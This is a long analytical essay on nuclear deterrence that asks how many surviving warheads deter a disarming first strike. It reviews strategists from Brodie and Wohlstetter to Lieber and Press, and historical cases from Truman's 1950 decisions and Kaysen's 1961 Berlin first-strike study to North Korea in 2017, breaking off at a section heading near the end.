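Some estimates put the number of cities needed as low as one. In 1959 the American strategist Bernard Brodie imagined a small nation with one thermonuclear bomb that it could certainly deliver on Moscow, and thought this would give the Soviet government "much pause". Boyd collects several later estimates. The Chinese general Pan Zhenqiang thought a devastating counter-attack on one or two big American cities would be enough. Among Indian strategists, Swaran Singh proposed aiming at five Chinese cities, Sujit Dutta thought three might do, and K. Subrahmanyam wrote that one bomb on one city was already unacceptable. Most of these writers came from countries with small arsenals, which had an obvious reason to believe small arsenals work.

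Boyd tries to infer the American threshold from the country's behaviour, much as economists infer what consumers want from what they buy. The United States has installed radiation detectors at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union, and about 1,400 at its own ports. It invaded Iraq partly because it feared that Iraq might one day build a nuclear bomb. President Obama said that one nuclear weapon exploding in a city would devastate the American way of life. Boyd concludes that any state that can explode one nuclear weapon in an American city may be able to deter the United States.

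This inference is flawed because the United States would gain nothing by accepting a terrorist's bomb. A government can spend heavily to avoid a pointless loss and still risk the same loss to prevent defeat in a major war, just as it sends soldiers into dangers it would never allow in a factory. Boyd considers this explanation but finds it hard to believe that leaders could consciously hold such different attitudes. The attitudes are consistent, though, if the stakes differ. His evidence does show that American leaders would regard the loss of one city as a national catastrophe, but they might still risk it if enough were at stake.

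Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the 1950s, objected to treating all nuclear wars as equally bad. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he listed postwar conditions that he called tragic but distinguishable, ranging from two million dead with economic recovery in a year to 160 million dead with recovery in a century. A leader who accepts this list has reason to prefer losing five cities to losing fifty, and might even think the smaller war worth fighting.

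Wohlstetter made a similar point, noting that more than 20 million Soviet citizens died in the Second World War and that the country recovered extremely well. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary who had helped run the American survey of bomb damage in Japan, cited Hiroshima. In the hearing published as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), he said that trains were running through the city two days after the bombing, and that most of the few people who had used shelters survived, even those directly beneath the explosion.

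These examples show that societies can survive enormous losses, but they are weak evidence that a leader would choose such losses. The Soviet Union lost 20 million people because Germany invaded it, not because Stalin decided that some goal was worth that many lives.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have better examples, because theirs involve choice. In a passage that Boyd quotes, they argue that wars always begin with at least one country taking a tremendous risk, often of losing more than a city, and they cite both world wars. In their 2020 book, *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, they add that annihilation was common in the ancient world, as at Carthage and Melos, and that the possibility did not stop states from fighting.

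Craig and Amadae (2021) reply in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, a review with the same title as the book, that the leaders of those two cities might have decided differently if they had known for sure what was coming. Nuclear weapons make the loss much easier to foresee. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told President Eisenhower in 1959 that eight bombs would end the United Kingdom. No European leader in 1914 had so clear an idea of what the war would destroy.

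Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, makes a different case for a larger arsenal, arguing that a state with more nuclear weapons has more resolve, pushes harder in a crisis and is more likely to win it. His 2018 book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, challenges Jervis's earlier *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) reply that advocates of superiority confuse deterring an attack with compelling a rival to make concessions. A small force may be excellent at deterring an attack even if it is useless for compelling concessions. Preble and Ruiz also dispute the usual readings of the Cuban missile crisis and other confrontations.

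Even if Kroenig is right about crises, a leader with superior forces would not necessarily knowingly sacrifice five cities, but could still bring about a war indirectly. Kahn observed that a nuclear threat is credible only if the state making it is willing to accept the retaliation. A leader who expects five warheads in return can therefore threaten more believably than one who expects 300, and may push a crisis to the point where war starts anyway.

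### Whether the warheads would arrive

Wohlstetter's main objection to Rovere was that the ten bombers would almost certainly not survive to retaliate. He thought other writers were also too confident about larger forces. The columnist Joseph Alsop had reassured readers that a Soviet attacker would have to hit 400 American bomber bases in NATO countries alone, but Wohlstetter put the true number at less than a tenth of that.

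Building more bases would not have solved the problem, because attacking a base cost less than adding one. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years. An intercontinental missile costing about $16 million might destroy the whole squadron on the ground. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's cost advantage at about ten to one or better.

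By this measure, ten warheads aboard an undetected submarine are a far better deterrent than Rovere's ten bombers. Wohlstetter thought the Polaris submarines then in development would be particularly good at surviving an attack, but he expected severe problems in getting a launch order to them and feared that their small missiles would carry too few decoys to get past strong defences.

A force that delivers only a few warheads may also have too few to destroy several cities. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons with an average accuracy of two miles would kill half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that it would take about 60 if the inhabitants had strong blast shelters. The estimate is dated, since missiles are now far more accurate and few cities have such shelters, but destroying a city may still take more than one warhead.

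Waltz argued that even weak and poor states could build nuclear forces that would survive a first strike, because bombs are small, easy to hide, and deliverable by truck or small boat. Boyd adds that a victim could wait weeks or months to retaliate, could do so without missiles, and could even build a new bomb if it still had the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a weapon. China has about 1.8 tons of weapons-grade plutonium, enough for more than 200 weapons by that measure, so if Boyd is right, destroying all of China's missiles would not disarm it.

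Boyd admits that this kind of retaliation is far from certain to succeed. The attacker would take extraordinary measures to stop it, although he doubts the attacker could keep them up for long. The attacker could also threaten further strikes in the meantime. A slow and improvised reply probably deters less than a submarine already on patrol. But because such a reply is possible, an attacker who cannot tolerate the loss of even one city has to destroy much more than the deployed weapons.

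### Whether anyone would order the launch

Suppose a first strike destroys all but five of a state's warheads and mostly spares its cities. The attacker still has thousands of warheads and threatens to use them on those cities if the victim launches any of the five. Retaliation might kill millions of people, would save nobody and would probably lead the attacker to destroy whatever is left. A leader who cares about the survivors therefore has a strong reason not to launch, and an attacker who expects this may not fear the five warheads.

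Nitze worried that even the United States could end up in this position. He told the Joint Committee on Defense Production that because Americans had so little civil defence, the Soviet Union could hold them hostage "to deter retaliation" after attacking American forces. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes a Soviet attack on American nuclear forces that limits civilian deaths, followed by a demand that the president surrender or die. The president can surrender and save 100 million American lives, or order submarines and bombers to attack Soviet cities. But the inhabitants of those cities have already left or taken shelter, and the Soviet Union has enough weapons in reserve to destroy American cities.

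In July 1976 Nitze presented Jimmy Carter, then a presidential candidate, with calculations that by the mid-1980s American retaliation after a Soviet first strike would kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, later Carter's secretaries of state and defence, were among those who objected that this was a worst case, based on questionable assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting. Even if the figure was right, it meant roughly 12 million deaths, more than the ten million that Michael Quinlan thought Britain needed to threaten. Nitze also worried about what Soviet leaders would risk in a crisis if they thought an American president would back down.

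A state with five warheads left would be in a much weaker position than Nitze's United States, which would still have had a large force at sea. South Africa's leaders faced a similar problem. In the 1970s and 1980s the country secretly built six nuclear bombs, ostensibly to counter Soviet- and Cuban-backed forces in Angola. Its leaders planned to reveal the bombs in stages and finally to threaten to use them on the battlefield, but officials never agreed on what to do if the threat failed. Boyd quotes one who would then have preferred to "throw in the towel", because using the bombs would have been suicidal and would have given the Soviet Union an excuse to use its own. But in this plan South Africa had not yet suffered a nuclear attack, and a government that had just suffered one might feel it had less to lose.

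Boyd answers that an attacker can never count on the victim to judge coolly. Defeated governments have often fought on with no prospect of winning, and some leaders would rather suffer another attack than the dishonour of failing to respond. The victims may also not see the first strike as restrained, since fallout from a massive attack on military targets would kill many civilians. Commanders who had lost contact with the capital might also launch without authorisation. Boyd cites the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green, who expect a nuclear state fighting a conventional war with the United States to have strong incentives to disperse its weapons and delegate the authority to launch them. The attacker would then have to worry about the anger and judgement of many officers, not just one leader.

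Governments can also try to commit themselves to retaliation in advance. A leader who would see no point in retaliating after an attack still has good reason beforehand to make retaliation look certain. Delegating launch authority helps. Britain's letters of last resort commit the country less than they seem to, because the prime minister can tell the submarine commander not to retaliate, and the instructions are secret. An automatic system would be the firmest commitment. The Soviet Union's Perimeter came close, but by most accounts it left the final step to officers in a bunker, who could have refused. Delegation and automation both have a serious drawback, since they make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

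Retaliation is still uncertain, but it does not have to be certain to deter an attack. An attacker who thinks the victim is as likely to give in as to launch still faces an even chance of losing several cities.

### What the attacker believes

A commitment to retaliate cannot deter an attacker who doesn't know about it. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter retaliation system secret during the Cold War, so the system could have done little to deter an American president.

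Some strategists have thought that a little doubt is enough to deter, because a leader who is unsure of finding every weapon will hold back. Wohlstetter warned defenders not to take too much comfort from this. They tend to assume that the attacker is as uncertain as they are, but the attacker knows its own missiles far better and can choose to strike when the defender is least ready. The Chinese analysts Li Bin and Nie Hongyi, whom Boyd quotes, worry that American leaders might wrongly believe they could destroy all of China's long-range weapons. China's weapons would then fail to deter an attack even though China could still retaliate.

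An attacker is more likely to wrongly expect that no warheads will survive when the opposing force is small. It could make that mistake by being wrong about only a few missile trucks if five warheads would really survive, but it would have to be wildly wrong if 300 would.

Boyd also writes that a defending government may take American speeches about nuclear terrorism at face value, mistakenly conclude that one bomb is enough to deter the United States, and then ignore a serious American threat.

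### Lieber and Press on how much is enough

Lieber and Press devote a chapter of their book to how much retaliation is enough and distinguish four answers. According to Craig and Amadae's summary, Lieber and Press also date when the Soviet Union progressed from one level to the next.

| Answer | What the defender needs | Soviet force at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Existential deterrence | Some possibility of nuclear retaliation, even from a vulnerable force | 1950–1955 |
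| Minimum deterrence | A small force that could destroy a few cities | 1956–1960 |
| Assured retaliation | Confidence that some weapons would survive and hit back | 1962–1964 |
| Assured destruction | Enough survivors to destroy the attacker's society | 1965–1990 |

Lieber and Press report that the United States kept trying to disarm the Soviet Union after the early 1950s, when it should have stopped if existential deterrence were enough to end the competition. It planned an overwhelming pre-emptive strike in case the Soviet Union threatened to attack, and even in the 1960s American leaders hoped to win a war by disarming the Soviet Union quickly. Lieber and Press conclude that a small or vulnerable force encourages the rival to look for a way to escape retaliation, so one state works to make its retaliation certain while the other works to prevent it. Assured destruction does not end the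 contest either, because the rival will still want to limit the damage. They expect China to add mobile missiles and the United States to get better at destroying or intercepting them, and their models of American strikes suggest that such efforts can succeed.

They also point out that states have attacked nuclear powers. China fought the United States in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain. These cases count against the broadest version of existential deterrence, in which nuclear weapons prevent any attack. Craig and Amadae answer that believers in the nuclear revolution claim only that nuclear powers will not wage major war on each other. None of the four attacking states had nuclear weapons at the time, and none was trying to destroy its opponent's arsenal.

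Craig and Amadae accept the book's technical claims for the sake of argument but dispute the conclusions it draws from them. They note that American military planners drew up ways to win a nuclear war throughout the Cold War, but political leaders made major concessions over Berlin and Cuba to avoid one, despite a massive advantage in weapons. They also argue that a policy can last without being rational. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and fought a ground war in Vietnam for a decade, and officials defended both on strategic grounds. Craig and Amadae argue that Carter's approval of a strategy for fighting a nuclear war in 1980 was a political choice, not a response to new Soviet weapons.

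This is a good reply to the claim that leaders were undeterred, but a less convincing one to the claim that small forces invite competition, because weapons for a first strike were built regardless of what presidents thought about using them. Craig and Amadae themselves expect China to protect its forces if the United States learns how to defeat them. A small force may therefore be enough only while the rival is not trying hard to overcome it.

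### Five warheads or 300

Forsyth (2017) argues in *Nuclear Weapons and Political Behavior* that a state needs only a small number of weapons for dramatic political effects, and that large totals do not matter. Payne (2016), who thinks numbers matter, complains that estimates of the number needed under the minimum-deterrence approach range from several weapons to hundreds. In 2010 a group of US Air Force personnel settled on 311 weapons, which they thought no state could withstand.

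Some of the disagreement is about what the weapons are for. *In a Nuclear World, Arms Control Is the Only True Deterrent*, by Preble and Ruiz, argues that we should ask what an arsenal is meant to do before asking how much is enough. The same arsenal can be excessive for one purpose and inadequate for another. Most people believe that a state would retaliate for an attack meant to destroy it. Far fewer believe that the United States would sacrifice Boston to defend Berlin, so an American president who wants to protect allies has more reason to reduce the damage that Russia could do in return.

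Supporters of damage limitation also want to be ready for war if deterrence fails. By McKinzie and colleagues' method, 124 large modern warheads would threaten a quarter of Americans. Three hundred would threaten many more, while five would probably threaten only a few percent. Reducing the number of warheads that arrive from 300 to five could save tens of millions of lives, which seems valuable even though both outcomes are catastrophes.

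Opponents can accept this. Preble and Ruiz argue that once a state has a survivable force that can inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation, further capability signals offensive intent and prompts rivals to respond. A rival may then build enough new warheads to restore the damage it could inflict, leaving both states poorer and more afraid of a first strike.

Much of the dispute is about what a leader expects to happen without a first strike. If the leader expects peace, attacking means accepting five nuclear explosions instead of none, and five arriving warheads probably deter about as well as 300. If the leader believes that the enemy is about to launch, the choice is between five explosions and 300, and striking first looks like a way to save lives. Boyd accepts that this kind of attack requires no great tolerance for risk, because some damage is coming anyway. Wohlstetter made a broader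 version of the point in 1958, when he called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks". A Soviet government that feared an American attack, a disastrous defeat in a peripheral war or a revolt in its satellites might see a surprise attack as the smaller risk.

A leader who expects war will care how many warheads a first strike would destroy, as well as how many would survive. A state with only five warheads, all well hidden, gives a frightened rival little reason to strike first, because the rival would face the same five warheads whoever started the war. A state with 300 warheads, of which only five would survive, is in more danger during a crisis, even though it could retaliate with the same number.

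## What leaders decided when the rival's arsenal was weak

Governments have rarely considered attacking a much weaker nuclear rival, but the few recorded cases are the closest we have to a test of how much retaliation deters a first strike. The stronger side did not attack in any of the six main cases. Nearly every theory of deterrence predicts this, so the losses leaders expected and the reasons they gave are more informative than the outcome. Some of the arsenal figures below are historians' estimates.

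| Case | Stronger side | Weaker side | Retaliation expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1950 | About 300 atomic bombs | About five | Soviet armies overrun much of Europe and Asia | No preventive war |
| Berlin, 1961 | About 3,400 weapons in the war plan | Several hundred bombers, at most eight known intercontinental missile sites | Anything from nothing to most of the Soviet force | No attack; the Soviet deadline lapsed |
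| Cuba, 1962 | About 5,000 strategic warheads | About 300 | Tens of warheads, by McNamara's later account | Blockade, then a deal |
| United States and China, 1964 | Tens of thousands of warheads | None | No nuclear retaliation | China tested its bomb |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Thousands of warheads | Perhaps 50, and no missile able to reach Moscow | A long land war, perhaps a few nuclear weapons | Threats, then talks |
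| United States and North Korea, 2017 | About 4,000 warheads | Perhaps 10 to 20 | Heavy shelling of Seoul, perhaps nuclear attacks on allies | Threats, then a summit |

### Preventive war before and after the first Soviet bomb

Until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some Americans wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war to force others to cooperate for peace. Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to. The administration disowned Matthews, the Air Force suspended Anderson, and President Truman said on the radio that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

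Moral objections were part of the reason. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) reproduces a diary entry from July 1948 in which Truman tells his defence chiefs that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it wipes out women, children and unarmed people. They were arguing about who should have custody of the bombs, but the remark suggests how he would have seen a preventive war.

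American planners also doubted that the bomb would win a war. In early 1949 the Trojan war plan assigned 133 atomic bombs to 75 Soviet cities. A panel under General H.R. Harmon concluded that even a perfect attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender. The attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but Soviet armies could still seize parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The panel nonetheless favoured using the bomb early if war came, because nothing else could do such damage so quickly. NSC-68, an April 1950 policy paper by Truman's advisers, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because the Soviet Union could still dominate most of Eurasia.

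The Soviet Union could do almost no damage to American cities, but its army could retaliate against America's allies. Truman therefore had strong reasons for restraint.

### Kaysen's first-strike study

Eleven years later the Soviet Union could reach American cities, but with few weapons. At Vienna in June 1961, Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers until December to accept a new status for West Berlin. American contingency plans began with ground operations to reopen access to the city. If those failed, the next step was SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for nuclear war.

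Carl Kaysen, who had just joined the White House staff, reported in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) that the full force under SIOP-62 would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population, and the part of it on alert would kill 37 percent. The attack would also hit China, even if China was not in the war. Kaysen asked whether this was an appropriate next step after the Soviet Union had repulsed three divisions on the German border. An attack on that scale would also give so much warning that Soviet retaliation was inevitable. Official estimates put American casualties at 16 million or more.

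Kaysen proposed studying a much smaller first strike, aimed only at the forces that could reach the United States. He started with 88 aim points: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases the bombers would use on the way to America, and 16 points at intercontinental missile sites. He allowed for at most eight missile sites, with two aim points each, and American planners could so far target only four of those sites.

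Smith (1961), in a summary also titled *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, set out the arithmetic for General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military representative. The staging bases could be hit later, which left 62 aim points for the first wave. Twenty-one of those were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. If a quarter of the aircraft turned back or failed to arrive, 55 would have to take off.

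*88 aim points − 26 staging bases − 21 shared targets = 41 bombers; 41 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 55*

The bombers would spread out, fly low to avoid Soviet radar and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of each other. American intelligence believed that Soviet air defences could do little against attacks from very low altitude. Kaysen thought the initial raid might kill between half a million and a million Soviet citizens. Most of the American force would stay in reserve, and Washington would tell Khrushchev that it would spare Soviet cities as long as he spared American ones.

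Using a small number of bombers made surprise possible, but it also made the plan fragile. Some Soviet weapons might escape however well the crews flew. Kaysen acknowledged that there could be more missile sites than he had counted, that some Soviet bombers might be in the air or at other bases, and that missile submarines might be at sea. He also called his figure of 25 percent for losses on the way "quite arbitrary".

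Kaysen estimated that the surviving Soviet force could be anything from zero to almost the whole arsenal, which he put at between 1,000 and 2,000 megatons. If ten percent of one illustrative force of 1,644 megatons survived, the Soviet Union would still have about 164 megatons. But Kaysen emphasized the lower end of the range, writing that "in thermonuclear warfare, people are easy to kill". He estimated that if only a few megatons fell on cities, between five and 13 million Americans would die, or three to seven percent of the population, because a few large weapons could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago.

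A few megatons is well under one percent of that illustrative force. Kaysen assumed that each Bear, a long-range Soviet bomber, carried four one-megaton bombs and each intercontinental missile carried seven megatons. One undetected bomber that got through American air defences could have killed millions of people, even if the raid had destroyed everything else.

### How Washington received the study

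Kaysen wrote in 1961 that there was "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success". He sounded more doubtful in a 1986 interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. He recalled that he and Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official who worked on the idea with him, "weren't very confident", and that they wanted to see what such a plan would look like, not to carry it out.

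Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, and Marcus Raskin, a White House staff member, criticized the exercise. One objection was that having a plan is the first step towards using it. Kaysen saw some merit in this, but answered that a president with no small plan might be more likely to use the enormous one. He made a similar argument in his study, where he wrote that the choice might be between his raid and SIOP-62 rather than between attacking and holding back. In that case, the raid could seem like the way to lose fewer Americans, even though several million were expected to die.

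Kennedy was interested enough to ask detailed questions, which Taylor passed on to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on 19 September in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer*. A narrow attack would leave medium-range missiles facing Europe, and Kennedy asked whether adding them to the first wave would make the target list too long for surprise. Kaysen had counted 25 aim points for these missiles. He suggested hitting them immediately after the first wave or deterring their use by threatening Soviet cities. Under both options, European allies would bear much of the risk of a plan meant to protect Americans.

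The next day Kennedy met General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers and long-range missiles. The surviving record of the meeting (Burr 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*) shows that Power doubted the latest intelligence that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads. He still advised that, if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the main targets. Kennedy did not comment on that advice, but asked how quickly the Soviet Union could fire its missiles. The answer came a week later: five to ten minutes if the missiles were fueled and their crews were on alert, and up to three hours if they were on routine standby.

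General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended SIOP-62 and tacitly rejected Kaysen's alternative. He worried that American forces might not survive long enough for a president to use them selectively. He did not object to striking first, which American plans already allowed if there was warning of a Soviet attack. Khrushchev withdrew his deadline on 17 October, and by then he and Kennedy were exchanging private letters seeking a settlement.

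No surviving document shows that Kennedy rejected the raid, whether because five million Americans might die or for any other reason. The ground war that would have forced him to choose never started. We can therefore learn from the Berlin crisis what advisers expected from a nearly successful first strike, but much less about how much retaliation Kennedy would have accepted.

### Cuba and McNamara's tens of warheads

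The American lead was still enormous in October 1962. A 1994 American Prospect article on first-strike planning quotes the defence analyst Anthony Cordesman's count of the two arsenals that month. The United States had roughly 1,500 medium bombers, 500 heavy bombers and more than 200 intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had 135 long-range bombers, which would have been easy targets for American air defences, and a few unreliable intercontinental missiles. This imbalance was one reason the shorter-range missiles Khrushchev sent to Cuba mattered so much.

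Kennedy's advisers mainly debated a conventional air strike on Cuba. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, nobody knew how many missile sites there were, so a strike might miss some. The remaining missiles could then be fired, or the Soviet Union could respond in Berlin. On 21 October, Taylor, who had replaced Lemnitzer as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that the military could destroy at most 90 percent of the known missiles. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. He later promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, reports that historians have largely abandoned the early story of a brilliant American victory and now see the outcome as a dangerous draw that owed something to luck.

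In his 1986 book *Blundering into Disaster*, McNamara explained why nobody in the president's circle wanted to attack the Soviet Union itself. He recalled that the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads and the Soviets had about 300. He wrote that he and Kennedy had not even considered a nuclear attack because they knew that tens of Soviet weapons would survive and kill millions of Americans.

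Supporters of minimum deterrence can reasonably cite McNamara's account, since tens of warheads are far fewer than the 400 he required for assured destruction two years after the crisis. It gives weaker support to the idea that one warhead is enough, because he expected more than one to survive. He also wrote it 24 years after the crisis, while campaigning for much smaller arsenals, and may have remembered the decision as clearer than it was.

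In his memoirs, quoted in The American Prospect, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said he would never have taken part in ordering a first strike, except possibly in response to a massive conventional attack on Western Europe. He did not make his refusal depend on how many Soviet weapons would survive.

### Kennedy's nuclear stalemate

The best contemporary evidence about expected retaliation comes from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small and very secret group that estimated the results of a nuclear war for the president each year. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) traces how its conclusions changed. In 1958 the subcommittee estimated that a Soviet attack in 1961 would kill 50 million Americans, but that the balance of strength would still favour the United States afterwards. Its 1962 report described two hypothetical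 wars in 1965, one of which began with an American pre-emptive attack, and found a net advantage for the United States in both.

Kennedy received his first briefing from the group in July 1961. The American Prospect's article interpreted it as a plan for an American surprise attack in late 1963. The National Security Archive rejects this interpretation because the report's summary, declassified later, describes a Soviet surprise attack that kills between 48 and 71 million Americans. Kennedy did ask at the meeting what a pre-emptive attack would do to the Soviet Union, and what would happen if the United States struck in the winter of 1962. CIA director Allen Dulles answered that a strike that winter would be much less effective than a later one because fewer missiles would be ready. Kennedy remarked to Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race," after the meeting or perhaps at another briefing.

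The 1963 report, which covered possible wars between 1964 and 1968, was much bleaker. It found that neither country could come through a full nuclear exchange without very severe damage and high casualties, even if the United States struck first. When the National Security Council discussed the report on 12 September, Kennedy asked whether American losses would be unacceptable to political leaders even after an American first strike. General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, said they would. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate.

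More directly than anything from Berlin or Cuba, this exchange links a president's judgement about striking first to the retaliation he expected. It does not show how little retaliation would have been enough to deter him. Johnson's group was predicting a large Soviet force, much of which would survive, so Kennedy did not have to say whether he would have accepted five million deaths, or one million.

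Officials also disagreed about what followed from the stalemate. Johnson thought nuclear war was now impossible if rational men were in charge. Rusk feared that if both sides believed this, one of them might push the other too far. American planners kept a pre-emptive option in case they learned that a Soviet attack was coming.

### China before its first bomb

While Soviet retaliation was becoming harder to escape, American officials were considering an attack on China, which had no nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, reconstructs the discussions from declassified files.

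The options for attacking China's nuclear programme included American air strikes, sabotage and raids by agents from Taiwan. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the political damage from an unprovoked attack. He added that bombing would probably only delay the programme, and that the United States might not know where all the important sites were. That worry was justified, because American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and it used uranium.

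On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They left open action if the United States and China were already fighting, and joint action with Moscow. China exploded its first bomb a month later.

China could not have retaliated with a single warhead, so fear of losing an American city cannot explain this decision. The stakes also seemed modest. The advisers thought they could tolerate a Chinese bomb, and they were right that China would need many years to threaten the United States.

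### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

Five years later China had perhaps 50 warheads, and now the Soviet Union was thinking about destroying them. The two countries had fought over an island in the Ussuri river in March 1969. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear installations. The question may have been a genuine inquiry, an attempt to frighten Beijing, or both.

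China had tested a hydrogen bomb but could deliver its weapons only with bombers and shorter-range missiles. Its leaders felt unsafe enough to leave Beijing for a time that October and put the armed forces on alert. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, had met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport in September, and border talks opened a few weeks later.

According to Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use very large bombs to end the Chinese threat for good. Nikolai Ogarkov, another senior officer, objected that one or two bombs would not destroy so large a country, and that a bigger attack could lead to an endless war. Shevchenko was not in the room for most of this argument in Moscow, so his account calls for some caution.

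If he was right, China's vast population and army protected it at least as much as its bombs did. American opposition probably mattered too. The case fits existential deterrence poorly, because China's several dozen weapons did not stop its more powerful neighbour from threatening it, even if they helped to prevent an attack.

### North Korea since 2017

In July 2017 North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles, and in September it tested what was probably a hydrogen bomb. President Donald Trump threatened "fire and fury", and H.R. McMaster, his national security adviser, spoke openly of preventive war.

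The reported objections were mostly about allies and conventional weapons. Steve Bannon, then Trump's chief strategist, said in August that there was no military solution until somebody could explain how ten million people in Seoul would not die from conventional weapons in the first half hour. He greatly exaggerated the number, but North Korean artillery could kill a great many people there. Rear Admiral Michael Dumont of the Pentagon's Joint Staff told Congress in a letter that autumn that only a ground invasion could find and destroy every part of the nuclear programme with complete certainty.

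Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore in June 2018. The internal records are still secret, so it is hard to know whether Trump came close to ordering an attack, or how much he feared for American cities rather than for Seoul.

### Why the stronger side held back

In 1950 and 1964, leaders decided against attacking even though nuclear retaliation was impossible or negligible. Kennedy might therefore have refused a first strike in 1961 or 1962 even if it had been certain to destroy every Soviet weapon on the ground. We can attribute his caution to the threat of nuclear retaliation only if we have evidence that the threat changed what he was willing to do. His 1963 exchange with General Johnson comes close to such evidence, but it concerned a war he did not want to fight anyway.

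The threat of conventional reprisal is probably the strongest alternative explanation for restraint. Soviet armies could have invaded Western Europe, China could have drawn an attacker into a long war, and North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul. States have been more willing to attack when they expected weaker retaliation. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. These attacks are some evidence that expected retaliation affects leaders' decisions, though the attackers could also count on air superiority and knew their targets well.

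Moral revulsion clearly affected Truman and Rusk, but it did not rule out nuclear first use. Rusk made an exception for Europe, and American planners kept a pre-emptive option for decades. Concern for allies is hard to separate from fear of retaliation, because the city within reach of the surviving weapons may be an ally's. The consequences of doubtful intelligence varied by case, since a missed target in the Soviet Union in 1961 could have led to the loss of New York, while one in China in 1964 would have meant that the nuclear programme recovered sooner.

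The six cases are also not fully independent. Kennedy, McNamara, Rusk and Bundy were involved in the debates over Berlin and Cuba, and McNamara, Rusk and Bundy also advised Johnson on China. If they were unusually cautious, half the cases reflect that caution. No leader in the six cases was assured by advisers that a strike would destroy everything and then refused because one or two warheads might be left.

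None of these leaders believed that a rival was about to gain permanent dominance, either. Truman's government came closest to believing this in 1950, because it was losing its nuclear monopoly and expected Soviet forces to become much more dangerous within a few years. But it could build more bombs, and did, and Truman had approved work on the hydrogen bomb that January. Waiting would have looked much worse if his advisers had thought that no later effort could restore the balance.

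### War games and a survey

War games let researchers watch officials make decisions, but without real consequences. In a Berlin game at Camp David, designed by the strategist Thomas Schelling, Kaysen played Khrushchev and John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, played Kennedy. An uprising broke out in East Berlin, and West German police rushed across to help. Schelling kept introducing new events, but the two players worked together to put down the revolt and restore the status quo. Kaysen told WGBH he was not sure whether this showed the limits of war games or only that he and McNaughton would have been better leaders.

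In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly examined 26 war games, most of which American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons whether or not their opponents had them, which matches the pattern in the historical cases. The games did not vary the number of retaliating warheads while holding everything else constant, so they cannot show how many it takes to deter a first strike.

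A survey can change one detail at a time. In 2019 Alida Haworth, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a preventive strike on North Korea. Most did not want one, but roughly a third did. Support for a nuclear strike hardly changed when the expected number of North Korean dead rose from 15,000 to 1.1 million. But deterrence depends on the deaths the attacker's own country would suffer, which the survey did not vary in this comparison. The respondents were also ordinary citizens who knew that nobody would act on their answers. A closer test would describe the same crisis to experienced officials and vary only how many warheads were likely to reach their own cities, from none to one, ten or a hundred.

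## The chance of success a rational attacker would need

A leader considering a disarming strike has to judge how likely it is to work and how bad a failure would be. Combining the two judgements gives the lowest chance of success at which attacking is better than waiting, and the share of the rival's warheads that the attacker would have to stop to get that chance. Both figures are usually very high, but they are much lower if the leader would accept more damage.

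### Attacking or waiting

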